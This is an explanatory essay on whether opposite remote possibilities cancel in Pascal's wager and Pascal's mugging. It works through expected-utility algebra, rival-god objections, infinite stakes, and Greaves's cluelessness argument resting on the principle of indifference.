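# Whether opposite low-probability possibilities cancel out in Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

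## The wager, the mugging and the arithmetic of pairing

Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging are two problems in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. In both, a very unlikely but enormous reward or punishment seems to outweigh an ordinary loss. The wager is a seventeenth-century argument for believing in God by the French mathematician Blaise Pascal. The mugging, which dates from 2007, replaces God with a stranger who asks for five dollars. A common reply to both is that an opposite possibility is just as unlikely and just as enormous, so the two cancel and the agent can decide on ordinary considerations, such as the five dollars. This reply is sometimes right, but a little algebra shows that the condition it depends on is mild for some stakes and extremely strict for others.

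### Expected utility

Both problems start from the rule that an agent should choose the act with the greatest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. An outcome's utility is a number for how much she values it. Its probability is her credence, which is how likely she thinks it is given what she knows. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, writes the expected utility of an option X as the sum, over every outcome o, of p(o) × u(o), where p(o) is the probability of o under X and u(o) is its utility.

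Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate the rule with a coin. Heads wins $10, tails loses $1, and the agent values money at face value. Taking the bet is worth (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5. Declining is worth 0, so she should take it. If the chance of winning is instead one in a million, the prize is $10 million and the loss is still $1, the bet is worth about 10 − 1 = 9. That is twice as much as the coin flip, although the agent will almost certainly lose her dollar. Under the rule, a large enough prize makes up for any chance of winning, however small, as long as the agent's utilities have no upper limit.

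Kosonen discusses two standard arguments for keeping the rule despite this feature. Over a long run of gambles, the average result is very likely to come close to the expected value, so the rule is very likely to be the best policy overall. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern also proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few plausible conditions (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C, and so on) chooses as though she were maximising expected utility. The long-run argument gives little support to the rule when the chances are tiny. In Kosonen's example, Satan offers humanity a coin flip every fifty years, with a coin heavily biased towards tails. Tails means fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth, and heads means an enormous number of happy planets. Pascal accepts every time because the gamble has the higher expected value. The practically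 certain result is a billion years of torture, so a policy of refusing would almost surely have gone better.

### Pascal's two problems

Pascal set out the wager in the unfinished notes now known as the *Pensées*. He held that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but everyone must live one way or the other, so the sensible course is to compare what each choice could win or lose: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, he first worked with even odds, like a gambler staking one life to win three, and then saw that the odds hardly matter. If God exists, wagering for God brings an infinitely good reward, and if God does not exist, the wagerer loses something finite. Infinity times any positive, non-infinitesimal probability is still infinity, so wagering for God has infinite expected utility, while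 wagering against has only finite expected utility. Anyone who gives God's existence such a probability should therefore wager for God, or at least take steps towards believing.

The mugging has the same structure as the wager, but its stakes are finite. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if he does not get it, to use powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows denote very fast growth. 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987; 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it; 3^^^^3 extends the pattern by one more arrow. Yudkowsky argues that the probability a sensible person gives the threat does not shrink as fast as the number of threatened deaths can grow. Take a probability written as a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has characters, then a 1, and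 multiply it by 3^^^^3. The product is still, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with an offer and used smaller numbers. His Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet, worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger, who says he comes from the Seventh Dimension, both has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because the offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation and the money is worth only one.

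Bostrom's Pascal also says that he has come to doubt the mathematics of infinity, and the mugger assures him that his own powers are finite. Ordinary addition and subtraction therefore work on everything in the mugging, which makes it a better test of the reply's arithmetic than the wager.

### The formula

According to the pairing reply, for every remote possibility in which paying brings an enormous gain, there is an equally remote one in which paying brings an equally enormous loss, so together they give no reason to pay. The best-known similar argument is the objection to the wager that there might be many gods, some of whom reward the wrong people. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, apply that objection to Bostrom's mugging case and call it the "many muggers" response.

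To put it in symbols, let c be the cost of paying, which the agent bears whatever happens next. Let V be the stake, the size of the enormous gain or loss. Let p be the chance that paying brings a gain of V, and q the chance that paying brings a loss of V. Suppose for now that refusing leaves things as they were, with an expected utility of 0. Then

expected utility of paying = pV − qV − c = V(p − q) − c.

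Paying beats refusing when this is more than zero, which happens when

p − q > c/V.

Let p be the probability of the possibility the mugger describes, and q the probability of the mirror possibility, which is similar except that the same act brings the opposite result. The remainder is p − q, and the break-even difference, c/V, is the remainder at which paying is exactly worth its cost. Strictly speaking, cancellation is the claim that the remainder is zero, so that the pair adds nothing to the comparison between paying and refusing. Refusing can still be right when the remainder is positive but below c/V.

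The sum depends on p and q only through their difference. For a given difference, it is the same whether both are tiny or both are close to a half. An agent therefore can't settle whether she should pay just by saying that both possibilities are absurdly unlikely, unless p itself is below c/V.

The formula also needs a finite V, since infinity minus infinity has no definite value.

### What happens after refusing

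So far refusing has been a safe option with nothing remote attached to it. That is unrealistic, and it tilts the comparison. Strange things might follow a refusal too, so there are four chances to keep track of:

| | Chance of gaining V | Chance of losing V |
|---|---|---|
| After paying | g₁ | h₁ |
| After refusing | g₂ | h₂ |

Each cell has an example in the literature. Bostrom's mugger, who promises bliss in return for the wallet, belongs under g₁, and Yudkowsky's, who kills people if he does not get five dollars, belongs under h₂. Hájek and Jackson give an example of h₁, in which the mugger, or anybody else, might inflict many days of misery on you *because* you handed over the wallet. Hiller and Hasan give one of g₂, in which Pascal turns the mugger down and another figure in the alley gives him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing.

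The expected utility of paying is now V(g₁ − h₁) − c, and that of refusing is V(g₂ − h₂). Subtract the second from the first and collect terms:

advantage of paying = V[(g₁ + h₂) − (h₁ + g₂)] − c.

This is the earlier formula with p standing for g₁ + h₂ and q for h₁ + g₂. All the reasons to pay go into p and all the reasons not to go into q, so a reward for refusing counts exactly the same as a penalty for paying. A threat likewise counts the same as a promise, so Yudkowsky's version and Bostrom's pose the same problem, and the pairing reply has to deal with both in the same way.

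An outcome that is equally likely whatever the agent does doesn't affect the comparison between acts. One of the first commenters under Yudkowsky's post objected that the mugger might kill all those people even after taking the money. That possibility raises h₁. If the mugger is exactly as likely to kill after payment as after refusal, then h₁ equals h₂, and his threat gives no reason to pay however many people he could kill. For the threat to give a reason, paying the five dollars must make him less likely to kill, though with so many lives at stake, a very small reduction can be enough.

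Hiller and Hasan think the mugger succeeds by filling in only one part of this table. He describes what will happen if Pascal accepts, and Pascal includes that possibility in his calculation but forgets to ask what else might happen if he declines. This seems right about Bostrom's dialogue, where Pascal never considers any remote consequence of keeping his wallet. But filling in the other cells shows Pascal only that there is something to subtract, not how much. Hiller and Hasan accept this. Their Mysterious Stranger concedes that if the totals on the two sides were unequal, "then maybe he should take your offer."

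### How exact the match must be

Suppose the stake is V = 10³⁰, the cost is c = 5, and p and q are both 10⁻²⁰. Without the mirror possibility, the offer would be worth pV = 10¹⁰, or ten billion, against a cost of 5. The mirror possibility cancels the ten billion, so paying loses 5 and the reply works in this case.

Now suppose q is one per cent smaller, at 0.99 × 10⁻²⁰. The difference between the two probabilities is then 10⁻²², far smaller than any probability people attend to in ordinary life. Multiplied by 10³⁰, it gives an expected gain from paying of 10⁸, less the five. An agent who judged the two possibilities "about equally likely" would be right by any everyday standard but would still make the wrong decision.

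How close would q have to be? The break-even difference is c/V = 5 × 10⁻³⁰. As a fraction of p, that is

c/(pV) = 5/10¹⁰,

or five parts in ten billion. If q falls short of p by more than that, the agent should pay. Nobody reaches a credence about operators from other dimensions to nine or ten significant figures by thinking it over, so at this stake a rough sense that the two sides are alike cannot carry the reply. Only a reason for thinking them exactly equal, or very nearly so, will do.

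With a stake of V = 10²¹, pV is only 10 and c/(pV) is one half. Refusing would then be correct even if the mirror possibility were barely more than half as likely as the original, so rough cancellation is enough. If the stake is below 5 × 10²⁰, the offer is not worth five even when q is zero, and the agent can refuse without having thought of a mirror possibility. The table keeps c at 5 and p at 10⁻²⁰ and varies only the stake.

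| Stake V | pV | Shortfall in q, as a share of p, at which paying breaks even | Result of paying if q is 1% below p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1 | none: refuse even if q = 0 | loses 4.99 |
| 10²¹ | 10 | one half | loses 4.90 |
| 10²⁴ | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | gains 95 |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 5 in 10 billion | gains 99,999,995 |

In the third column, the permitted shortfall is one divided by pV/c, the number of times over the offer seems to repay its cost before anyone mentions a mirror possibility. So the more tempting the offer looks at first, the more exact the cancellation has to be. In Bostrom's case, the mugger's offer is worth 100 times its price, so q can fall short of p by one per cent before Pascal ought to pay. If the mirror possibility were 98 per cent as likely as the original, he would get two happy days in expectation for the price of one. If the mugger had promised a thousand times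 more and Pascal's credence had not changed, the permitted shortfall would have been one part in 100,000. In Yudkowsky's case, it is too small to write in ordinary notation.

The stakes must match as closely as the probabilities, because two possibilities cancel only if the product of probability and stake is the same for both. In the 10³⁰ example, a mirror possibility that is exactly as likely as the original but one per cent less bad leaves the same hundred million in expected value uncancelled. Pairing a threat to kill a certain number of people with a vague chance of "something equally good" hides this, because so vague a description allows differences far larger than the break-even point.

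An agent who finds q larger than p will refuse to hand over the five dollars, but remote possibilities may still determine much of what she does. In the 10³⁰ example, a q that is one per cent too large gives her a reason worth a hundred million to keep the money, and she would then have to make considerable sacrifices to avoid paying. Yudkowsky makes this point in the discussion under his post, about an imagined AI that calculates its probabilities strictly and has no wish for them to balance. He tells a critic that the problem is the same if the differential is negative. The reply can therefore succeed in two senses. It may show that the agent should refuse, which only requires q to be large enough. Most people who offer it seem to want to show that she can ignore the remote possibilities altogether, and for that q must be neither too far below p nor too far above it.

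### Where the disagreement lies

People who accept expected utility agree on this algebra but disagree about the size of p − q, for several reasons that are easy to confuse.

Some of the disagreement is about what could make p equal to q. One possibility is the principle of indifference, under which an agent with no more reason to expect the gain than the loss must give them the same credence. That would make p and q exactly equal, however large the stake. If the agent instead works out each probability separately, for instance from how complicated a description each possibility needs, the two would be very unlikely to agree to ten digits.

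The mugger has also said that he will reward the gift of a wallet. Hájek and Jackson note that Pascal's calculation seems to apply to any passer-by, since someone who has said nothing might also have magic powers and a plan to reward such gifts. But with a silent passer-by, it is hard to find anything that favours reward over punishment. A commenter replying to the pairing argument under Yudkowsky's post wrote that people keep their word more often than chance would dictate. If that is even slightly true of strangers with impossible powers, p is larger than q, and the worked example shows how slight the tendency can be and still matter.

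The table above held p fixed while V grew, but one can reject that assumption. Early in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would return with 100 livres and a much lower chance that he would return with 20,000. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* distinguishes three cases. If probability shrinks more slowly than the reward grows, pV rises without limit, the mugger can always find an offer that works, and p and q must match ever more closely for the opposite possibilities to cancel. If probability shrinks in proportion to the reward's growth, pV stays constant and a bigger promise gains the mugger nothing. If it shrinks faster, then beyond some size the offer is not worth the cost, even with no mirror possibility against it.

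Finally, the formula covers only one pair of possibilities, whereas Hiller and Hasan suppose that there are practically endless remote possibilities on either side, each with a partner on the other. For a finite number of pairs, the formula becomes the sum of V(p − q) over all pairs, minus c. With infinitely many pairs, even if each pair comes to exactly zero, adding the same gains and losses in a different order may give a different total, or no total at all.

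## Rival gods and infinite stakes

Critics of Pascal's wager have used a version of the pairing reply since the eighteenth century, long before Pascal's mugging was proposed. They pointed out that Pascal had left other gods out of his calculation. Because Pascal's stake is infinite, the reply cannot work by subtracting one payoff from another, but the possibility of rival gods still weakens the wager in other ways.

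### The wager's table and the gods missing from it

In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) sets out the choice using p for the agent's credence that God exists and f₁, f₂ and f₃ for finite values.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₂ |
| Wager against God | f₁ | f₃ |

Wagering for God means taking up a way of life that fosters belief and continuing in it until death. For any ordinary positive p, the ∞ in the first row outweighs everything else in the table.

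Diderot replied in 1746 that an imam could argue the same way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists later examples of rivals to Pascal's God. The philosopher J. L. Mackie suggested that salvation might lie with the Anabaptists, the Mormons, the Sunni Muslims or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. James Cargile showed how easily anyone can produce more examples, since for every real number x we can imagine a god who would rather contemplate x than do anything else.

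As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* explain, a rival god matters only if he offers an infinite reward, because the infinite reward from Pascal's God would outweigh any finite one. This probably rules out Kali and Odin. The rival's demands must also conflict with those of Pascal's God. If all the gods saved anyone who believed in some supreme being, the agent would not need to know which of them was real. A rival possibility can also involve no god. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober imagine undiscovered laws of nature that give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, call this possibility Atheism+.

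Jeff Jordan, a defender of the wager, has argued that an agent who can't tell which god to choose is still better off choosing one, since atheists win nothing. That would be right if every rival god rewarded only his own followers. But Martin (1983), in *Pascal's Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God*, considers, among other possibilities, a "perverse master" who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards them for not doing so. If such a god might exist, atheists also have a chance of infinite reward.

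### Ties and undefined sums

Rival gods can disrupt the calculation in two ways, which people often fail to distinguish when they say the gods "cancel out". Let p be the agent's credence in a god who gives infinite bliss for wagering, and q her credence in a rival.

Suppose the rival gives infinite bliss for refusing. Wagering has an expected utility of p × ∞, which is ∞, and refusing has an expected utility of q × ∞, which is also ∞. The two acts would tie even if p were 99 per cent and q were one in a trillion, so the tie doesn't depend on p and q being alike. Cancellation should also let the agent decide on ordinary considerations, but this tie does not. If wagering costs five dollars, its expected utility is ∞ − 5, which is still ∞, so she has no reason even to save the five dollars.

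Now suppose that the rival inflicts infinite misery for wagering, while refusing brings only finite consequences. The expected utility of wagering is (p × ∞) − (q × ∞), or ∞ − ∞. Treating this as zero would be inconsistent, because ∞ + 5 = ∞, and so (∞ + 5) − ∞ would equal 0 if one added first and 5 if one cancelled the infinities first. Oppy (2018), in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, therefore leaves ∞ − ∞ undefined. An act with undefined expected utility is neither better nor worse than an act with an expected utility of 200, nor equal to it, so the rule of maximising expected utility gives no answer.

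Jackson and Rogers show how easily this happens with an example in which Christianity and Islam each promise heaven to their own followers and hell to everyone else. Believing in either then has an expected utility of ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, while atheism has an expected utility of −∞ and looks like the one clear mistake. Once the agent gives some credence to Atheism+, the expected utility of atheism becomes undefined too, and she can no longer rank any of the three.

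### Every act already has infinite expected utility

Infinite stakes create a problem for the wager even without rival gods. Hájek, developing a point made by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff, grants Pascal all his premises and a single God. He then imagines an agent who tosses a coin and wagers for God on heads and against on tails. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same infinite expected utility as wagering for God outright. The same is true of wagering for God only if a die lands six, or only if a particular lottery ticket wins.

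He also argues that whatever a person does, she should give some positive credence to ending up as a believer. She might go for a beer and be converted next year, and even a committed devil-worshipper might come to believe in God. Because any positive credence multiplied by ∞ is ∞, going for a beer and worshipping the devil have infinite expected utility as well. If she also thinks that any act might lead to infinite punishment, the expected utility of every act is undefined instead. Pascal's argument gives her no reason to wager for God in either case.

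Bradley Monton replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an agent whose coin lands tails is back where she started, so she has the same reason to toss again. If she keeps tossing, she will almost surely wager eventually. Steven Robertson answered with a sequence of dice with 4 sides, then 9, then 16 and so on. An agent who wagers only if a die lands on one chosen face has no better than an even chance of ever wagering, however long she rolls. Kenny Easwaran and Monton countered that she would be certain to wager if she could roll at uncountably many moments, though they concede that nobody could do this. Even if Monton is right that repeated tossing leads to wagering, he has not shown that wagering now has a higher expected utility than having the beer.

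### Letting probabilities count again

Hájek points out that ∞ multiplied by any positive probability is still ∞. This lets Pascal's argument work for any positive credence in God, but it also ruins the argument, because the probability that an act will lead to salvation stops mattering. That is hard to believe, as an example from Jackson and Rogers shows. An agent can pursue either of two equally good heavens, with a 0.999999 chance of reaching the first and a 0.000001 chance of reaching the second. Anyone would choose the first, although both options have infinite expected utility.

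George Schlesinger therefore proposed a further rule that, when the expected utilities are infinite, one should choose the act most likely to secure the reward. This rule ranks the outright wager above the coin toss. Roy Sorensen objected that the rule is ad hoc because it lacks the kind of theorems that support maximising expected utility. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, takes the complaint seriously but notes that for finite prizes the rule is one of the standard axioms of decision theory. The axiom says that, of two gambles for the same prizes, one should prefer the gamble with the better chance of the better prize.

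One could instead give salvation the infinite value ω from the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway constructed. ω obeys ordinary algebra. Half of ω is less than ω, and pω − qω equals (p − q)ω, so equal infinities subtract to zero. The formula for finite stakes works again, with a break-even difference of c/ω, which is smaller than any ordinary positive number. But ω + 1 is greater than ω, whereas Pascal wrote that adding one to infinity adds nothing. Hájek takes him to mean that nothing could be better than salvation. Hájek presents this as a dilemma, because a value that nothing can increase also seems to be one that halving cannot reduce.

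Bartha avoids this problem by replacing each outcome's standalone utility with *relative utilities*, which measure how good one outcome is compared with another, using a third outcome as the baseline. With salvation as the standard, an outcome gets 0 if the agent would exchange it for any chance of salvation, however small. Salvation and salvation plus a dollar both get 1, because she would not risk salvation at all to get the dollar. If her credence in God is p, wagering outright is worth p, and tossing a fair coin to decide whether to wager is worth p/2. The coin toss is therefore worse than wagering outright, and still no outcome is better than salvation.

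Schlesinger's rule does not cover infinite punishments. Bostrom (2011) extends it to cover them in *Infinite Ethics*. The paper is about how to act morally in a universe that may already contain infinite good and bad, but its *extended decision rule* also applies to the wager. Under this rule, an agent chooses the act for which the probability of an infinite good minus the probability of an infinite bad is greatest. If several acts tie, the agent chooses the one with the highest expected value, calculated as if only finite values were at stake.

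An agent might have a credence of 1 in a million in a god who gives infinite bliss for wagering, and 0.9 in a million in a rival god. The table lists her chances in millionths.

| | Rival gives bliss for refusing | Rival gives misery for wagering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected utility | tie at ∞ | wagering undefined |
| Schlesinger's rule | wager: 1 against 0.9 | wager: 1 against 0, with the misery left out |
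| Extended decision rule | wager: 1 against 0.9 | wager: 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 against 0 |
| Relative utilities | wager: 1 against 0.9 | wager, if bliss and misery are equally weighty |

If the two credences in the right-hand column were swapped, Schlesinger's rule would still favour wagering, since refusing offers no chance of bliss, but the extended decision rule would favour refusing by 0.1 in a million.

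The condition in the last cell can change which choice is better. With damnation as the base, suppose the agent is indifferent between ordinary life and an even gamble between salvation and damnation. Wagering then beats refusing by 0.05 in a million. But if she would need at least a 60 per cent chance of salvation to give up ordinary life for such a gamble, damnation weighs more with her than salvation does, and the same credences favour refusing. Bostrom's subtraction gives infinite good and infinite bad equal weight. As with finite stakes, two possibilities offset each other only if both the probabilities and the stakes match.

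These comparisons do not depend on the cost of wagering, which could be five dollars or every pleasure the agent would otherwise have had. The break-even difference, c/V, shrinks towards zero as V grows, and with an infinite stake and ordinary probabilities it is zero. If the credence in the rival rises from 0.9 to 0.999999999 in a million, the agent should still wager. Under the extended decision rule, infinite stakes cancel only if the two credences are exactly equal. The finite values then decide, and she should refuse and keep her five dollars. Bostrom doubts that our credences would ever balance so exactly. He points out that if they do not, the agent should accept the certain ruin of a million human species for an extra 0.00000000000001 per cent chance of infinite good.

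### Which gods to count

If the smallest difference in credence can settle the matter, the agent needs to know which gods deserve any credence and how much. A defender of the wager has to address the rival gods as a class, because they can offset Pascal's God together even if each is less likely than he is. For example, if a thousand gods would punish wagering and each has a credence of one in a billion, their combined credence is one in a million, enough to offset a god with a credence of one in a million who would reward it.

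In *Pascal's wager revisited*, Jordan (1998) argues that invented theologies should get a credence of exactly zero. He says it is logically possible that Jones had no parents, but she would be unreasonable to give this any credence, and the same goes for a theology with nothing in its favour except logical possibility. Giving zero credence to something possible means that a clever bookmaker could in principle offer Jones a set of bets on which she might lose but could never gain. Jordan thinks this is harmless because the bookmaker would have to be nearly omniscient. He seems to me to rely too heavily on the comparison with Jones, since she has overwhelming evidence that she had parents and nobody has comparable evidence about which gods do not exist.

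Elsewhere Jordan appeals to tradition, arguing that generations of believers have examined the established religions, while nobody has examined the gods that philosophers invent for thought experiments. Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, replies that this will persuade only people who already respect the tradition, whereas the wager is meant for people who do not. Surviving long scrutiny is also weak evidence for a belief, since the belief that demons cause disease survived centuries of it. Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, likewise rejects the restriction to traditional religions. Even under that restriction, serious rivals remain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, which Saka also wrote, gives the example of an atheistic Buddhism in which only those who clear their minds reach nirvana, so filling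 one's mind with thoughts of God would prevent one from reaching it.

James Franklin offers a narrower defence, that Pascal was writing for men of the world in the Paris of 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Saka answers that such men knew about Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the paganism of Greece, Rome and the Americas. Lebens (2020), in *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends*, argues that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for ignoring all religions but one when they face the wager. As Lebens says, this argument yields a Jewish Pascal, a Christian one and a Muslim one. It may therefore excuse each of them for wagering as he does, but it doesn't help an undecided outsider choose between the three religions.

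Pasternack would rather exclude gods by how they affect a decision table. A trickster such as the Norse god Loki, who rewards his devotees on a whim, leaves cells in the table that nobody can fill in. A god who saves everyone gives no reason to prefer one act to another. An agent who bet on an evil deceiver would trust her reasoning to lead her to a being who corrupts it. A god who awards eternity for wearing purple slippers conflicts with the assumption, which Pasternack takes from Kant, that the universe is ultimately just. No sincere wagerer could choose a god who forbids wagering.

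The extended decision rule supports Pasternack's view of the god who saves everyone. This god adds the same probability of infinite good to every act, so he doesn't affect how the acts compare. The god who forbids wagering is harder to remove. Perhaps the agent can't consistently wager on him, but he could still punish her for wagering on Pascal's God. Deleting the row for wagering on him leaves the column for his existence in the decision table, so her credence in him still counts against wagering on Pascal's God. Pasternack acknowledges that the argument about purple slippers depends on Kant being right about practical reason.

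Bartha makes a bolder proposal, in which the agent repeatedly adjusts her credence in each god in proportion to how good a bet he is, and accepts only credences that settle at stable values. Suppose she starts with a credence of one half in a jealous god, who saves only his own followers, and one half in a god who saves everyone. Wagering on the jealous god saves her whichever god exists, so her credence in him rises to 2/3, then 6/7, then 42/43, and approaches 1. Pascal's God is jealous in this sense, so the procedure seems to favour him. Oppy replies by imagining a cartel of jealous gods, each of whom saves anyone who wagers on any member. An agent who starts with equal credence in all the gods on Oppy's list, which includes a lone jealous god and a cartel of two, ends up with all her credence in the cartel. He also describes a god who rewards people for virtuously refusing to wager, to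 whom the procedure does not apply at all. More basically, he doubts that what an agent stands to gain from a belief is ever an adequate reason to think it more likely.

Jackson and Rogers include the rival gods in their calculation. They give each worldview a finite amount of pleasure or pain per year, multiply by the agent's credence, and see what ratio the totals approach as the years increase. Their fictional agent, Peter, has a credence of 0.5 in atheism, 0.03 in Islam and 0.01 in Christianity, with the rest spread over five other views. Atheism is his best choice after one year but his worst after ten thousand. In the limit Islam comes first, with 5 to Christianity's 3 and atheism's 2, because Peter finds it as likely as any other view on which only believers are saved for ever, and its hell is twice as painful as most. Jackson and Rogers accept this result because they want to show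 only that infinite consequences deserve special attention, whichever religion benefits. They think most people's credence in Atheism+ is too low for it to come first.

Jackson and Rogers answer the objection that there are infinitely many possible gods by saying that every decision table leaves out possibilities, and religion should be no exception. But ordinary decisions can safely leave out possibilities that are too unlikely, given what is at stake, to change the answer. Here a god with a credence of one in a trillion could change it. Including every god raises a separate problem of how to add up infinitely many terms. Oppy notes that an agent can give positive credence to every god on a countable list, with 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the next and so on, but not to one god for every real number, so Cargile's gods cannot all have positive credence. Jackson and Rogers also need a limit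 on how much pleasure a person can feel in a given time. They concede that without it, a worldview could promise so much pleasure that it would win even with almost no credence, which is how the mugger's offer works.

The remaining arguments concern which god is more probable. William Lycan and Schlesinger appeal to simplicity, as scientists do when several theories fit the data. An absolutely perfect being is the simplest god to describe, because all his other traditional attributes follow from his perfection, whereas a god with a favourite number needs extra detail. Armour-Garb (1999), in *Betting on God*, argues that simplicity will not solve the problem, and Saka also rejects the appeal to simplicity. Duncan (2018) disputes the next step, from a perfect god to one who saves only believers. He finds such exclusiveness so unlikely on moral grounds that we cannot justifiably call the traditional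 Christian god more probable than one who favours religious sceptics, and he concludes that the wager is indeterminate. Under the extended decision rule, however, finite values determine the choice only if the two credences are equal. Duncan's argument does not establish that they are equal without a further principle that we should give two possibilities equal credence when we have no reason to favour either.

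## The case that the possibilities cancel

The main argument for exact cancellation is that an agent has no reason to give a possibility more credence than its opposite. Tom McCabe made a version of this argument in 2007, in one of the first comments on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*. He wrote that we might be living in a simulation, and that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP might cause a near-infinity of death and suffering in the world outside it because the AIs in control there are strangely programmed. He types the letters anyway, because he knows of no connection between them and disaster, and typing them might just as easily save lives. McCabe thought the same reasoning applied to paying the mugger five dollars, since refusing could as easily make the threatened deaths less likely as more likely.

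One commenter agreed with him about the keyboard but not about the mugger, arguing that there is no evidence either way about QWERTYUIOP, whereas a threat is at least slight evidence that the speaker will carry it out. Someone else doubted even the keyboard case, because the operator of the simulation might have planted the idea of those letters in a person's mind. Still, a cleaner example would be hard to find, since nobody has promised or threatened anything about the letters, so opposite possibilities probably do not cancel anywhere if they do not cancel there.

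### Actual and expected consequences

McCabe did not explain why the two credences should be exactly equal. Greaves offers an explanation in *Cluelessness* (2016) while working on a different problem, which is that we can foresee only a small part of what our acts will cause. Suppose she helps an old lady across the road on her way home. For the rest of the day, both of them are in slightly different places from where they would have been, and they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a few seconds' delay almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. The resulting child will do different things and have different descendants from the child who would otherwise have existed. The difference between the two lives probably matters more than the old lady's safe crossing, and the number of people whose existence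 depends on Greaves's decision to help grows with each generation.

Greaves argues that the good and bad effects of an act almost certainly do not cancel out in the long run. Suppose that each effect makes the world one unit better or one unit worse, with equal probability and independently of the others. The running total is then a random walk. Its average value is zero, but its average distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. That distance is about 8 units after 100 effects and about 800 after a million. Nearly everything has cancelled in the sense that 800 is a tiny fraction of a million. But if helping the old lady is worth one unit, the unforeseen effects matter 800 times as much as the help, and this ratio grows with the number of effects. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will turn out better than another.

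Expected consequences are another matter. Let E₁ and E₂ be two possible futures, with values v₁ and v₂. The agent has a credence of r that helping would lead to E₁ and walking on would lead to E₂, and a credence of s that it is the other way round. These two hypotheses contribute

r(v₁ − v₂) + s(v₂ − v₁) = (r − s)(v₁ − v₂)

to the difference in expected utility between helping and walking on. This is V(p − q) from the formula for the mugging, with v₁ − v₂ as the stake. Greaves's claim is that r and s must be equal, because the agent has no particular reason to think that the connection runs one way rather than the other. The contribution is then exactly zero. The same is true of every other unforeseeable effect, so the agent can decide by thinking about the old lady.

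This is consistent with the random walk, because the agent can be nearly certain that her choice will make an enormous difference without having any idea whether it will be good or bad. She also does not need to know how good either future would be. Feldman argued that expected value is even harder to know than actual value, because the agent would have to estimate the total expected value of each act. Greaves replies that only the difference in expected value between the acts matters, and the unforeseeable effects add nothing to it.

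In an example from Chappell (2023), *The Cluelessness Objection*, an agent must pull a magic lever to the left or the right. She knows that the fate of the world depends on her choice but cannot tell which side is safe. Suppose we add that pulling it to the left costs five dollars. She should then pull it to the right, because the possibilities for the world cancel exactly and the five dollars settles the choice. People who offer the pairing reply want the same result in the mugging. However, even a slight reason to think that left was the safe side would outweigh the five dollars.

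### The principle of indifference

Greaves's step from having no reason to favour either direction to giving both equal credence relies on the principle of indifference. The principle applies to claims that are *evidentially symmetric*, which means that the agent has no more reason to believe one than another. Greaves states it for any mutually exclusive claims Q₁ to Qₙ that are evidentially symmetric for the agent. If Q is the claim that one of them is true, then

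C(Qᵢ | Q) = C(Qⱼ | Q) for all i and j,

where C is any set of credences the agent could rationally have and C(Qᵢ | Q) is her credence in Qᵢ on the assumption that Q is true. For example, if you know only that someone is about to toss a coin, your credence in heads should be one half.

Without a rule of this kind, we could not criticise an agent who admits that she has no reason to associate helping with E₁ but still has a credence of 0.9 that helping leads to E₁. When the stakes are as high as in the mugging, a far smaller bias could decide what she does, so the argument needs a rule that requires the two credences to be exactly equal.

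James Lenman objected to this step in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Consequentialism is the theory that only an act's consequences determine whether it is right, and Lenman argued that if it were true, we would have no idea what we ought to do. For example, a doctor who saved a pregnant woman many centuries ago seems to have acted well, but the woman might turn out to have been an ancestor of Hitler. Lenman rejected the reply that unknown consequences make no difference to expected value, arguing that it relies on the principle of indifference, which he thought was false. Greaves agrees that her argument needs some form of the principle.

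Many philosophers share Lenman's view because the principle seems to contradict itself. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who named it in 1921, illustrated the problem with a book whose colour we do not know. In Norton's retelling in *Problems for Probability*, we have no more reason to think that the book is red than that it is not, so our credence in red should be one half. By the same reasoning, our credences in black and in blue should each be one half. But these credences add up to 3/2, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities cannot add up to more than 1.

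Philosophers call this the problem of multiple partitions, where a partition is a way of dividing up the possibilities. "Red or not red" is one partition, and a list of n colours is another, which would give red a credence of 1/n. One could try to save the principle by applying it only to natural partitions, but Greaves points out that a list of colours is not especially natural, since nothing determines whether turquoise should be separate from blue and green. We also can't use the finest partition, because colours form a continuous spectrum and, as Norton notes, we can always divide an interval of it further.

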